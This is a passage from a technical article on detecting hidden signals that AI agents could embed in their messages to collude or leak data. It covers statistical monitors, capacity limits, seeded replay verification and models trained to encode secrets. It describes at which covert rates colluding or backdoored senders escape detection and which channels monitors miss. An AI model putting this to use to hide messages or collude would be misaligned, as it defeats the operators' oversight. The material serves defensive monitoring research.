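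| Messages | Total relative entropy (nats) | General limit on the margin | Best possible margin | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | None | 0.68 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5 | None | 0.89 | 80% |

For one message, the monitor can reach the general limit by flagging every "large", but that gives a false-positive rate of 50%. At a tolerable false-positive rate, detection takes far more messages than the limit would suggest. After 100 messages, the limit would allow a detection rate of 51%, but the best test with 1% false positives reaches only 9%.

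The sender with the wrong temperature would lose the protection of the general limit sooner, after about 73 choices between "has" and "contains", because its mistake adds about 0.027 nats per choice.

A monitor that misses some messages also loses evidence. Ghanem shows that if a monitor observes a random quarter of the traffic, the relative entropy available to it is at most a quarter of the total, again assuming that contributions add up. For 100 messages at 0.005 nats each, the limit on the margin would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

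### The square root law

An imperfect sender could keep the total evidence small by signaling less often as the conversation gets longer. Its total payload could then grow only in proportion to the square root of the traffic. This is the *square root law*, which goes back to Andrew Ker and to later work by Tomáš Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich.

To derive the law for independent choices, suppose the sender signals in a share $\beta$ of them. Its choices follow $P_0$ when it isn't signalling and another distribution, $Q$, when it is. Overall they follow

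$$P_\beta = P_0 + \beta(Q - P_0)$$

For small $\beta$, we can expand the logarithm in the relative entropy:

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_\beta) \approx -\beta \sum_x \big(Q(x) - P_0(x)\big) + \frac{\beta^2}{2} \sum_x \frac{\big(Q(x) - P_0(x)\big)^2}{P_0(x)}$$

The first sum is zero because the probabilities in each distribution add up to one. If $c$ is the second sum, the relative entropy per choice is about $c\beta^2/2$, so signalling half as often leaves about a quarter as much evidence per choice.

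Over $n$ choices the total is $nc\beta^2/2$. To keep this at or below $\varepsilon$, the sender needs

$$\beta \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{cn}}$$

If each signalling choice carries $b$ bits, the total payload is

$$nb\beta \leq b\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon n}{c}}$$

Suppose the data agent normally writes "has" 90% of the time but uses the two words equally often when it signals, so each signalling choice carries one bit. Suppose also that the receiver knows which choices carry the signal. Then $c$ is 1.78, and with a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 nats the payload is $0.075\sqrt{n}$ bits. The table compares this payload with the limit for a sender that matches the baseline exactly.

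| Choices | Imperfect sender (bits) | Exact sender (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 4,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 75 | 470,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 750 | 47,000,000 |

With 100 times as much traffic, the imperfect sender can hide only ten times as much information. The amount it can hide per choice therefore falls towards zero as traffic grows, while the exact sender's stays the same. A sender with a lot to say does much better by matching the expected distribution exactly than by signalling rarely.

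The law assumes that signalling itself causes the mismatch, so signalling less reduces it. A sender that misjudges the baseline by a fixed amount may not be able to reduce the mismatch this way. If the wrong temperature affects every message, for example, the evidence grows at the same rate however little the sender hides.

### Is there a rate that is always safe?

Ghanem claims that each false-positive rate has a fixed covert rate, $r^*$, below which detection is infeasible. The argument is that a sender below this rate can make its mismatch so small that the detection rate falls to the false-positive rate.

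Under the square root law, a sender can't sustain a constant covert rate undetected if its match to the expected distribution is imperfect and the monitor can keep watching. Each message adds some evidence, and the total grows without limit. A sender that adds 0.005 nats of evidence per message would typically push a well-tuned e-process past a threshold of 100 after about 920 messages. Halving the covert rate would cut the evidence per message to about a quarter and raise that count to about 3,700.

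Wang and Moulin also point out that a sender could meet one of Cachin's definitions and the monitor's error rate could still fall to zero. The definition requires only that the relative entropy *per item* tend to zero, so the total can keep growing. For example, if the total after $n$ tokens is $0.01\sqrt{n}$ nats, the average per token falls from 0.0001 nats at 10,000 tokens to 0.00001 at a million, while the total rises from 1 nat to 10.

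Ghanem's claim becomes correct if it specifies how long the monitor watches. For each length $n$, the monitor is unlikely to detect hidden messages sent below a certain rate, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an imperfect sender. If the sender matches the expected distribution exactly, the safe rate doesn't depend on $n$ and can be as high as the entropy of the text.

Giving agents more tools should raise $r^*$ as the paper defines it, although Ghanem says it lowers $r^*$. With more places to hide a signal, a sender would distort each one less and could send faster before detection became feasible. Ghanem's practical conclusion that tools make detection harder still follows. The paper contains no measurements that could locate the threshold $r^*$, because its results are placeholders for experiments still to come.

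The calculations above assume that the monitor has an exact baseline. In practice, an inexact baseline may create a floor similar to the one Ghanem describes, though for a different reason. Suppose the data agent's honest use of "large" drifts between 48% and 52% from month to month. A monitor that allows for this drift can't treat a steady 51% as evidence, however many messages it reads. A sender that stays inside the range could therefore keep signalling at a constant rate. The monitor could lower this floor by improving its baseline.

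Ghanem also considers senders that spread a payload over several sessions. A monitor that starts over with each session discards the evidence from earlier ones, which helps an imperfect sender avoid detection. Ghanem suggests linking sessions by a stable identifier for each agent and running a sequential test across all of them.

### How little collusion needs

Agents that have already agreed on a plan may need to exchange very little. In Ghanem's planned experiments, each round of collusion has a payload of one to three bits, such as which supplier should win an auction. This size is an assumption of the design, but it is plausible because choosing among $N$ options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Three bits are enough to identify one of eight suppliers, and one bit is enough to signal "go ahead" or "wait".

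At the entropies given earlier, an exact sender could hide three bits in about three to ten tokens on average. If it could only choose between "has" and "contains", it would need at least 20 such choices to guarantee three bits. The imperfect sender in the table above would need about 1,600. Copying out a 100-kilobyte file at 0.3 bits per token would take about 2.7 million tokens, so limits on the covert rate are much more useful against the theft of large files than against collusion.

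Repeated collusion gives the monitor more evidence against the imperfect sender. Suppose the sender wants to fix 50 auctions with three bits each. If the monitor judges each auction separately, the sender needs 1,600 choices per auction, or 80,000 in total, to keep the margin in each at 5 percentage points. If the monitor pools the evidence from all 50, the sender needs about four million choices to keep the overall margin that low. Pooling doesn't help against an exact sender, because none of the auctions provides any evidence to pool.

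### Leaving less room for a signal

Since an exact sender can't hide more bits than its messages have entropy, the operator can reduce the entropy. To see what this would cost, let $T$ be the facts that the sender is supposed to report and $M$ the message. If the facts are all that the message needs to convey, its entropy has two parts:

$$H(M) = I(M;T) + H(M \mid T)$$

The mutual information $I(M;T)$ measures how much the receiver learns about the facts from the message. The rest of the message's entropy, $H(M \mid T)$, comes from the different ways of expressing those facts. Ideally, the operator would remove $H(M \mid T)$ without changing $I(M;T)$.

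A fixed format limits hidden signals fairly well when a message reports simple facts. "The file has 212 rows" could also be written as "There are 212 rows in the file" or in many other ways. If 16 versions were equally likely, the choice between them could hide four bits. The reply `{"rows": 212}` has no such variation if the software also fixes the spacing and field order. Ghanem notes that tool calls leave less room for a signal when the software accepts only structured input, strips spaces or converts equivalent inputs to one standard form.

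The values inside the format can still carry a signal. A confidence score from 0 to 100 has up to 6.7 bits of entropy, and the monitor may have no way to check whether the sender's actual confidence was 83 or 84. Replacing the score with low, medium or high cuts the maximum to 1.6 bits, but the receiver loses information it might need. A row count is safer because the monitor can count the rows.

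Complicated work makes the trade-off worse. An operator could limit a critic agent to the replies "approve", "revise", "reject" and "escalate", which carry at most two bits per message, but the critic could then no longer explain which step of a plan was wrong. Adding a field with 16 types of error would let it explain more, but would also add up to four bits of entropy. If only one error type is correct, the critic could use those bits for a hidden signal only by giving a wrong answer, which a second reviewer might catch. If several are defensible, it could signal through its choice among them without saying anything false.

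Lowering the temperature reduces entropy without restricting the format. If the data agent chooses "has" 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will choose that word 98.8% of the time at 0.5. The entropy falls from 0.47 bits to 0.095, and the number of choices needed to guarantee one hidden bit rises from seven to 57. The agent's output also becomes less varied, which matters when it is supposed to propose several different plans.

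A low temperature limits only the signals that depend on random sampling. A colluding model could still make its most likely word depend on a secret in its input, and at a temperature of zero it would write that word every time. The monitor would need a baseline from an honest model to detect that a different word should have been the most likely.

Operators would also have to restrict timing and tool use. If an agent can reply after any of four distinguishable delays, the delay can carry two bits even if the text is fixed. Sending replies on a schedule would remove this channel but make the system slower.

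The US Department of Defense faced a similar trade-off with *covert channels*, which let programs on the same computer exchange information against the rules. Hopper and colleagues describe its guidance, the Light Pink Book, which includes procedures for eliminating them. Where elimination is too expensive, the book recommends limiting the channels' capacity and auditing the system for signs of their use.

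For AI agents, limiting capacity would help mainly against large leaks. Suppose an operator replaces 500-token messages, with 1.1 bits of entropy per token, with a form that has three fields and four options in each. The maximum payload falls from about 550 bits to six. Leaking a 100-kilobyte file would then take at least 133,000 messages instead of about 1,500. But two agents need only three bits to choose one of eight suppliers, so they could still do that with a single form.

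## Can re-running the sender's model show what it should have said?

If an attacker replaces the data agent's coin toss between "large" and "big" with encrypted bits, no test of the text alone can detect the change, however long the text is. But the original toss depended on a seed, and a monitor that knows the seed can work out which word the agent should have written. An encrypted bit produces that word only half the time, so a signal spread over ten choices has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all of them and escaping detection.

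The seed also lowers the earlier limit of $H(X)$ hidden bits in traffic $X$. If the monitor knows the input $C$ and the seed $S$, the limit becomes

$$k \leq H(X \mid C, S)$$

If the monitor's computer gets exactly the same probabilities as the sender's, the input and the seed determine every token. The entropy is then zero, so the message cannot carry a hidden signal.

### One prescribed token

Many servers, including those that run vLLM, use the seed in a slightly different way from the method described earlier, which draws a point on a line. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the software generates a random number $g_i$ from the seed for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's score $z_i$, and writes the token with the highest total:

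$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The random numbers follow a distribution that ensures each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. Over many seeds the output looks like ordinary sampling, but any one seed determines a single token.

Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.5 and "contains" a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 1, "has" leads by 0.51 in raw score. If the seed adds 0.20 to the score of "has" and 0.90 to the score of "contains", then "contains" wins by 0.19. A monitor that finds "has" in the log has therefore found a mismatch, even though "has" is the more common word and would not stand out in a frequency count.

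### The steps of a replay

Rinberg and colleagues describe a system designed to run this check. A trusted program outside the server chooses the seed. The log records the prompt, the reply, the seed, and the exact versions of the model and the code. A separate verification server, with a clean copy of the model, tests a random sample of the logged replies.

The verification server reads the prompt and the logged reply in a single pass and computes the scores at every position, given the tokens the sender actually wrote. It adds the random numbers from the seed, finds the prescribed token at each position, and compares it with the logged one. It doesn't write the reply again from the beginning, because one different token would change everything after it. Reading text this way is also typically three to five times as fast as writing it.

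The operator can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages carry a signal, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, since $0.99^{460}$ is about 0.01. If it takes 100 such messages to detect the signal reliably, the operator would have to sample about 12,460 messages for the same chance of including enough. These figures assume that the attacker can't predict which messages the operator will check.

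The seed has to come from outside the server for a similar reason. A server that chose its own seeds could run the model on the same prompt with many seeds and pick which reply to send, and any of those replies would pass the check.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two computers correctly running the same model on the same text don't always get the same probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and produced 80 different replies. The main cause is rounding, which depends on the order of additions. That order can change with the type of GPU (the processor that runs the model), the software, and the *batch size*, the number of requests the server handles together. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size alone altered 0.36% to 0.59% of tokens in a small Llama model's replies, counting each reply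 only up to its first difference.

The output of *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, can also vary because the choice of sub-networks can depend on the other requests in the batch.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the logged token matched the prescribed one. The monitor in these tests used an H200 GPU and vLLM.

| What the server ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
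|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as the monitor | 99% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Older GPU (A100) | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three-quarters of the tokens matched, because at most positions only one token is likely. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest output from different software differed from the replay almost as much as output from a degraded model did. Simply counting mismatches is therefore a poor test.

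The size of each mismatch is more useful. If the server sent token $x$ and the seed prescribed $\hat{x}$, the gap between them is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat{x}} + T g_{\hat{x}}) - (z_x + T g_x)$$

The gap is zero when the tokens agree. If the seed had given "contains" 0.72 instead of 0.90, the word would have scored highest by only 0.01, and a small rounding difference could have changed the result. A gap of 3 would be very hard to explain by rounding. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found innocent mismatches at roughly 10% to 40% of positions where the two leading tokens were closest, but at fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart.

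Karvonen and colleagues could use the average gap to tell 4-bit models apart from the originals almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Their method also resisted a trick that defeats perplexity tests, in which the server adjusts its temperature until the average surprisal looks normal.

The method worked less well when the monitor had to accept replies from several kinds of hardware, because each additional kind widens the range of replies that count as normal. With replies from both GPU types in the baseline, the AUC for detecting that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 was only 0.77, even after 10,000 tokens.

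Averaging can also hide rare tampering. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that replaced 1% of draws with a random pick from the top two tokens, a rough stand-in for a sender that signals occasionally. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the fault. A score that used only the most extreme gaps did, though it needed 10,000 tokens.

Some mismatches come from an incorrect record of the input. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using a temperature of zero so no seed was needed. Two of the companies whose outputs diverged from the reference used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explained much of the difference.

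### The leak that remains

Rinberg and colleagues want to prevent the theft of model weights. Weights are so large that stealing them takes a long time if each reply can carry only a little data.

Rather than guess how an attacker would encode the weights, they calculated the most that any method could send. If the monitor would accept any token in a set $A_t$ at position $t$, an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can send at most

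$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits. In their experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If a 500-token reply has ten such positions with two options each, and one option everywhere else, it can carry at most 10 bits. By the earlier estimates, the same reply could hide 150 to 560 bits from a monitor without the seed.

They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. The monitor estimated how likely rounding was to have produced each token under the known seed, and labelled the token *safe* if that probability was high enough. It labelled the remaining tokens *suspicious* if they ranked near the top of the model's raw scores and *dangerous* if they ranked lower.

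For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum. Theft would be more than 200 times slower, so one that would otherwise take two days would take over a year.

The maximum in this comparison is the capacity of the whole vocabulary, about 16 bits per token, so the remaining 0.5% is about 0.08 bits per token. A sender that keeps its text normal is already limited to roughly 0.3 to 1.1 bits per token, so the slowdown for that sender would be closer to 4 to 14 times.

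The abstract puts the false-positive rate below 0.01%, but this counts only dangerous tokens, and up to another 0.5% of tokens could be suspicious. The discussion repeats the 0.5% figure and describes the false-positive rate only as "minimal". An example in the appendix uses a rate of 0.1%, for a looser setting that could leak almost one bit per token.

The 0.01% rate is also per token, so about 5% of ordinary 500-token replies would contain at least one dangerous token. An operator that investigated every such reply would soon be overwhelmed, so the monitor has to combine evidence across replies. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to the operator.

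### Evidence from many replies

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine it with an e-process, which limits the total risk of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts. Because 41% to 87% of innocent replies contain at least one mismatch, they track seven events instead of just whether a reply contains any. Each event requires a mismatch with a minimum gap between the two leading tokens, ranging from any gap at all to a gap of more than 2.

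For each model, 125 ordinary replies were used to set the seven gap sizes, and another 125 to estimate how often ordinary traffic triggers each event. The monitor keeps a running score for each event and raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. This threshold gives a 0.5% risk of a false alarm from the scores. Another 0.5% is added in case the calibration replies triggered the events unusually rarely, for a total of 1%.

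The test used 250 further prompts, with one ordinary reply and one tampered reply per prompt in each setting. The researchers drew from these replies at random, with replacement, to build 1,000 streams of 250 replies. The streams show how much the order and selection of replies matter, but they are not 1,000 independent trials. None of the ordinary streams caused an alarm.

One attacker knew the model, the prompt and the token probabilities, but not the seed. It sent between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The monitor caught it in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. Without the seed, this attacker couldn't tell which positions were near-ties, so many of its mismatches had gaps too large for rounding to explain.

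The other attacker also knew the seed and could limit its changes to near-ties. The table lists this attacker's covert rate in bits per token, followed by the share of streams in which the monitor caught it.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069: 0% | 0.0182: 46% | 0.0357: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103: 6% | 0.0258: 100% | 0.0474: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096: 0% | 0.0238: 0% | 0.0464: 2% |
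| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068: 0% | 0.0165: 0% | 0.0304: 0% |

Detection depends on more than the covert rate. The monitor always caught the attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.0304. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. Their innocent mismatches were more frequent and more often had large gaps, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the choice of sub-networks amplifies rounding differences, but four models are too few to establish this.

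Their servers handled one request at a time. On a busy server, the batch size keeps changing, which might produce more innocent mismatches and make detection even harder. The operator would need to calibrate the monitor on its own traffic from a period when it knows the server was clean.

An attacker who has taken over the whole server would normally have the seed, because the server uses it to draw tokens. To keep it secret, the operator would have to draw tokens on a separate, protected system, or reveal the seed only after the server has committed to its tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies let customers set the seed so that they can check the service themselves. This conflicts with keeping the seed secret, because a customer working with the attacker would know it.

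Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the three labels from Rinberg and colleagues, using an alarm that went off at the first token labeled dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of ordinary streams but never for the attacker without the seed, whose tokens all ranked high enough to be labeled suspicious instead. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that alarm rule. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B this attacker sent 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.08 that the 0.5% limit implies. The limit therefore seems to depend on the operator also acting when there are too many suspicious tokens.

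### Removing the rounding differences

If a replay reproduced every calculation exactly, near-ties could no longer explain a mismatch, so a single mismatch would show that something was wrong. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that ordinary servers are already close to this. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, the software, the number format, the batch size and the way the model was split across GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

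Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a server is running, so the log would need just one more whole number for each step of the calculation. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a monitor wouldn't need to own the same hardware. Most of the program's tests covered individual parts of a small model, and they also included one complete pass.

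Another approach is to make the result independent of the batch size. vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have modes intended to do this. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores these modes produced when the same request ran under different conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 that varied the size of the pieces in which it processed the prompt. These failures may exaggerate the problem for replay, because a tiny difference in the scores usually doesn't change the chosen token.

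Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its results don't depend on these conditions, given some assumptions about the surrounding software. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-independent mode, but more slowly than either program's usual modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's batch-independent software reduces speed very little, so exact replay may soon be practical for large operators.

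### Small secrets

Until replay is exact, some hidden bits will get through. The attacker that the monitor never caught on Qwen3-30B-A3B sent about 8.5 bits in an average reply of 280 tokens. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 30 replies, and a full stream of 250 replies could carry about 2,100 bits.

Even a successful alarm may come too late. On Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, the median alarm came after 85 replies. By then the attacker would have sent nearly 1,000 bits, enough for almost four such keys. The three bits needed to choose one of eight suppliers would fit in a single reply.

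Rinberg and colleagues suggest two ways to make the check stricter. The operator could hold each reply until it passes, and regenerate any that fail. The server could also follow a fixed rule when several tokens are nearly tied, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, so that the monitor could predict the exact token in most of those cases.

Neither change would stop a server from signalling through the timing of its replies.

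### Who can run the check?

To re-run the sender's model, a monitor needs the model's weights, complete input and seed. A company that operates all its agents can have these, but two companies whose agents negotiate with each other will rarely share them. The weights are valuable, and the input may contain private instructions, customer data or the results of tool calls. Each company could replay its own agent's messages, but the other would have to trust the result.

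Karvonen and colleagues found that a compressed record of the model's internal activations could reveal a 4-bit model after only two tokens. But such a record shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it chose the words. A server could write any text, run the model over it, and supply a valid record.

Cryptographic proofs could let an outsider check a calculation without repeating it. Older methods were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that needed about 2,600 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by having the server commit to its weights and intermediate results, then prove only a random sample of the steps. It covers models with up to 70 billion parameters.

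If $b$ of $M$ steps are wrong and the monitor checks $s$ of them, the chance of missing every wrong step is

$$\binom{M-b}{s} \bigg/ \binom{M}{s}$$

If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the monitor checks 50 of them, it misses the error 95% of the time. An attacker who tampered with 100 replies in this way would have a 0.6% chance of going undetected, but one who needed to tamper with only one would probably succeed. As with the activations, a proof that covers the model's scores but not the seeded draw would leave the choice of token unchecked.

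### Signals that come from the model itself

Replaying a colluding sender can reproduce its hidden signal, whether the instructions to collude are in the model's weights or in its input. A more exact replay matches the original message, including the signal, more closely.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) considers a bank that runs an open model on its own computers to protect its data. Unknown to the bank, someone has trained the model to encode secrets from its prompts in ordinary-looking replies, and an outsider can extract those secrets once the replies become public. The bank could re-run the model, reproduce each reply exactly, and find nothing wrong.

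Comparing the model with its version from before the extra training might not help either. Harmless training also changes what a model writes, and the hidden signal's effect on the output can stay within the normal range of such changes. The paper points instead to earlier evidence that the secret is unusually easy to extract from such models' activations, where a simple classifier might find it.

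A monitor can still use replay to investigate a suspect model by changing its input. Suppose the data agent wrote "contains" after receiving a message from another agent. The monitor can remove that message and run the model again with the same seed. If the prescribed word changes to "has" by a wide margin, the message caused the change, because the random numbers were the same both times. Honest messages also affect what an agent writes, so the change is evidence of a hidden signal only if the message should not have affected the choice.
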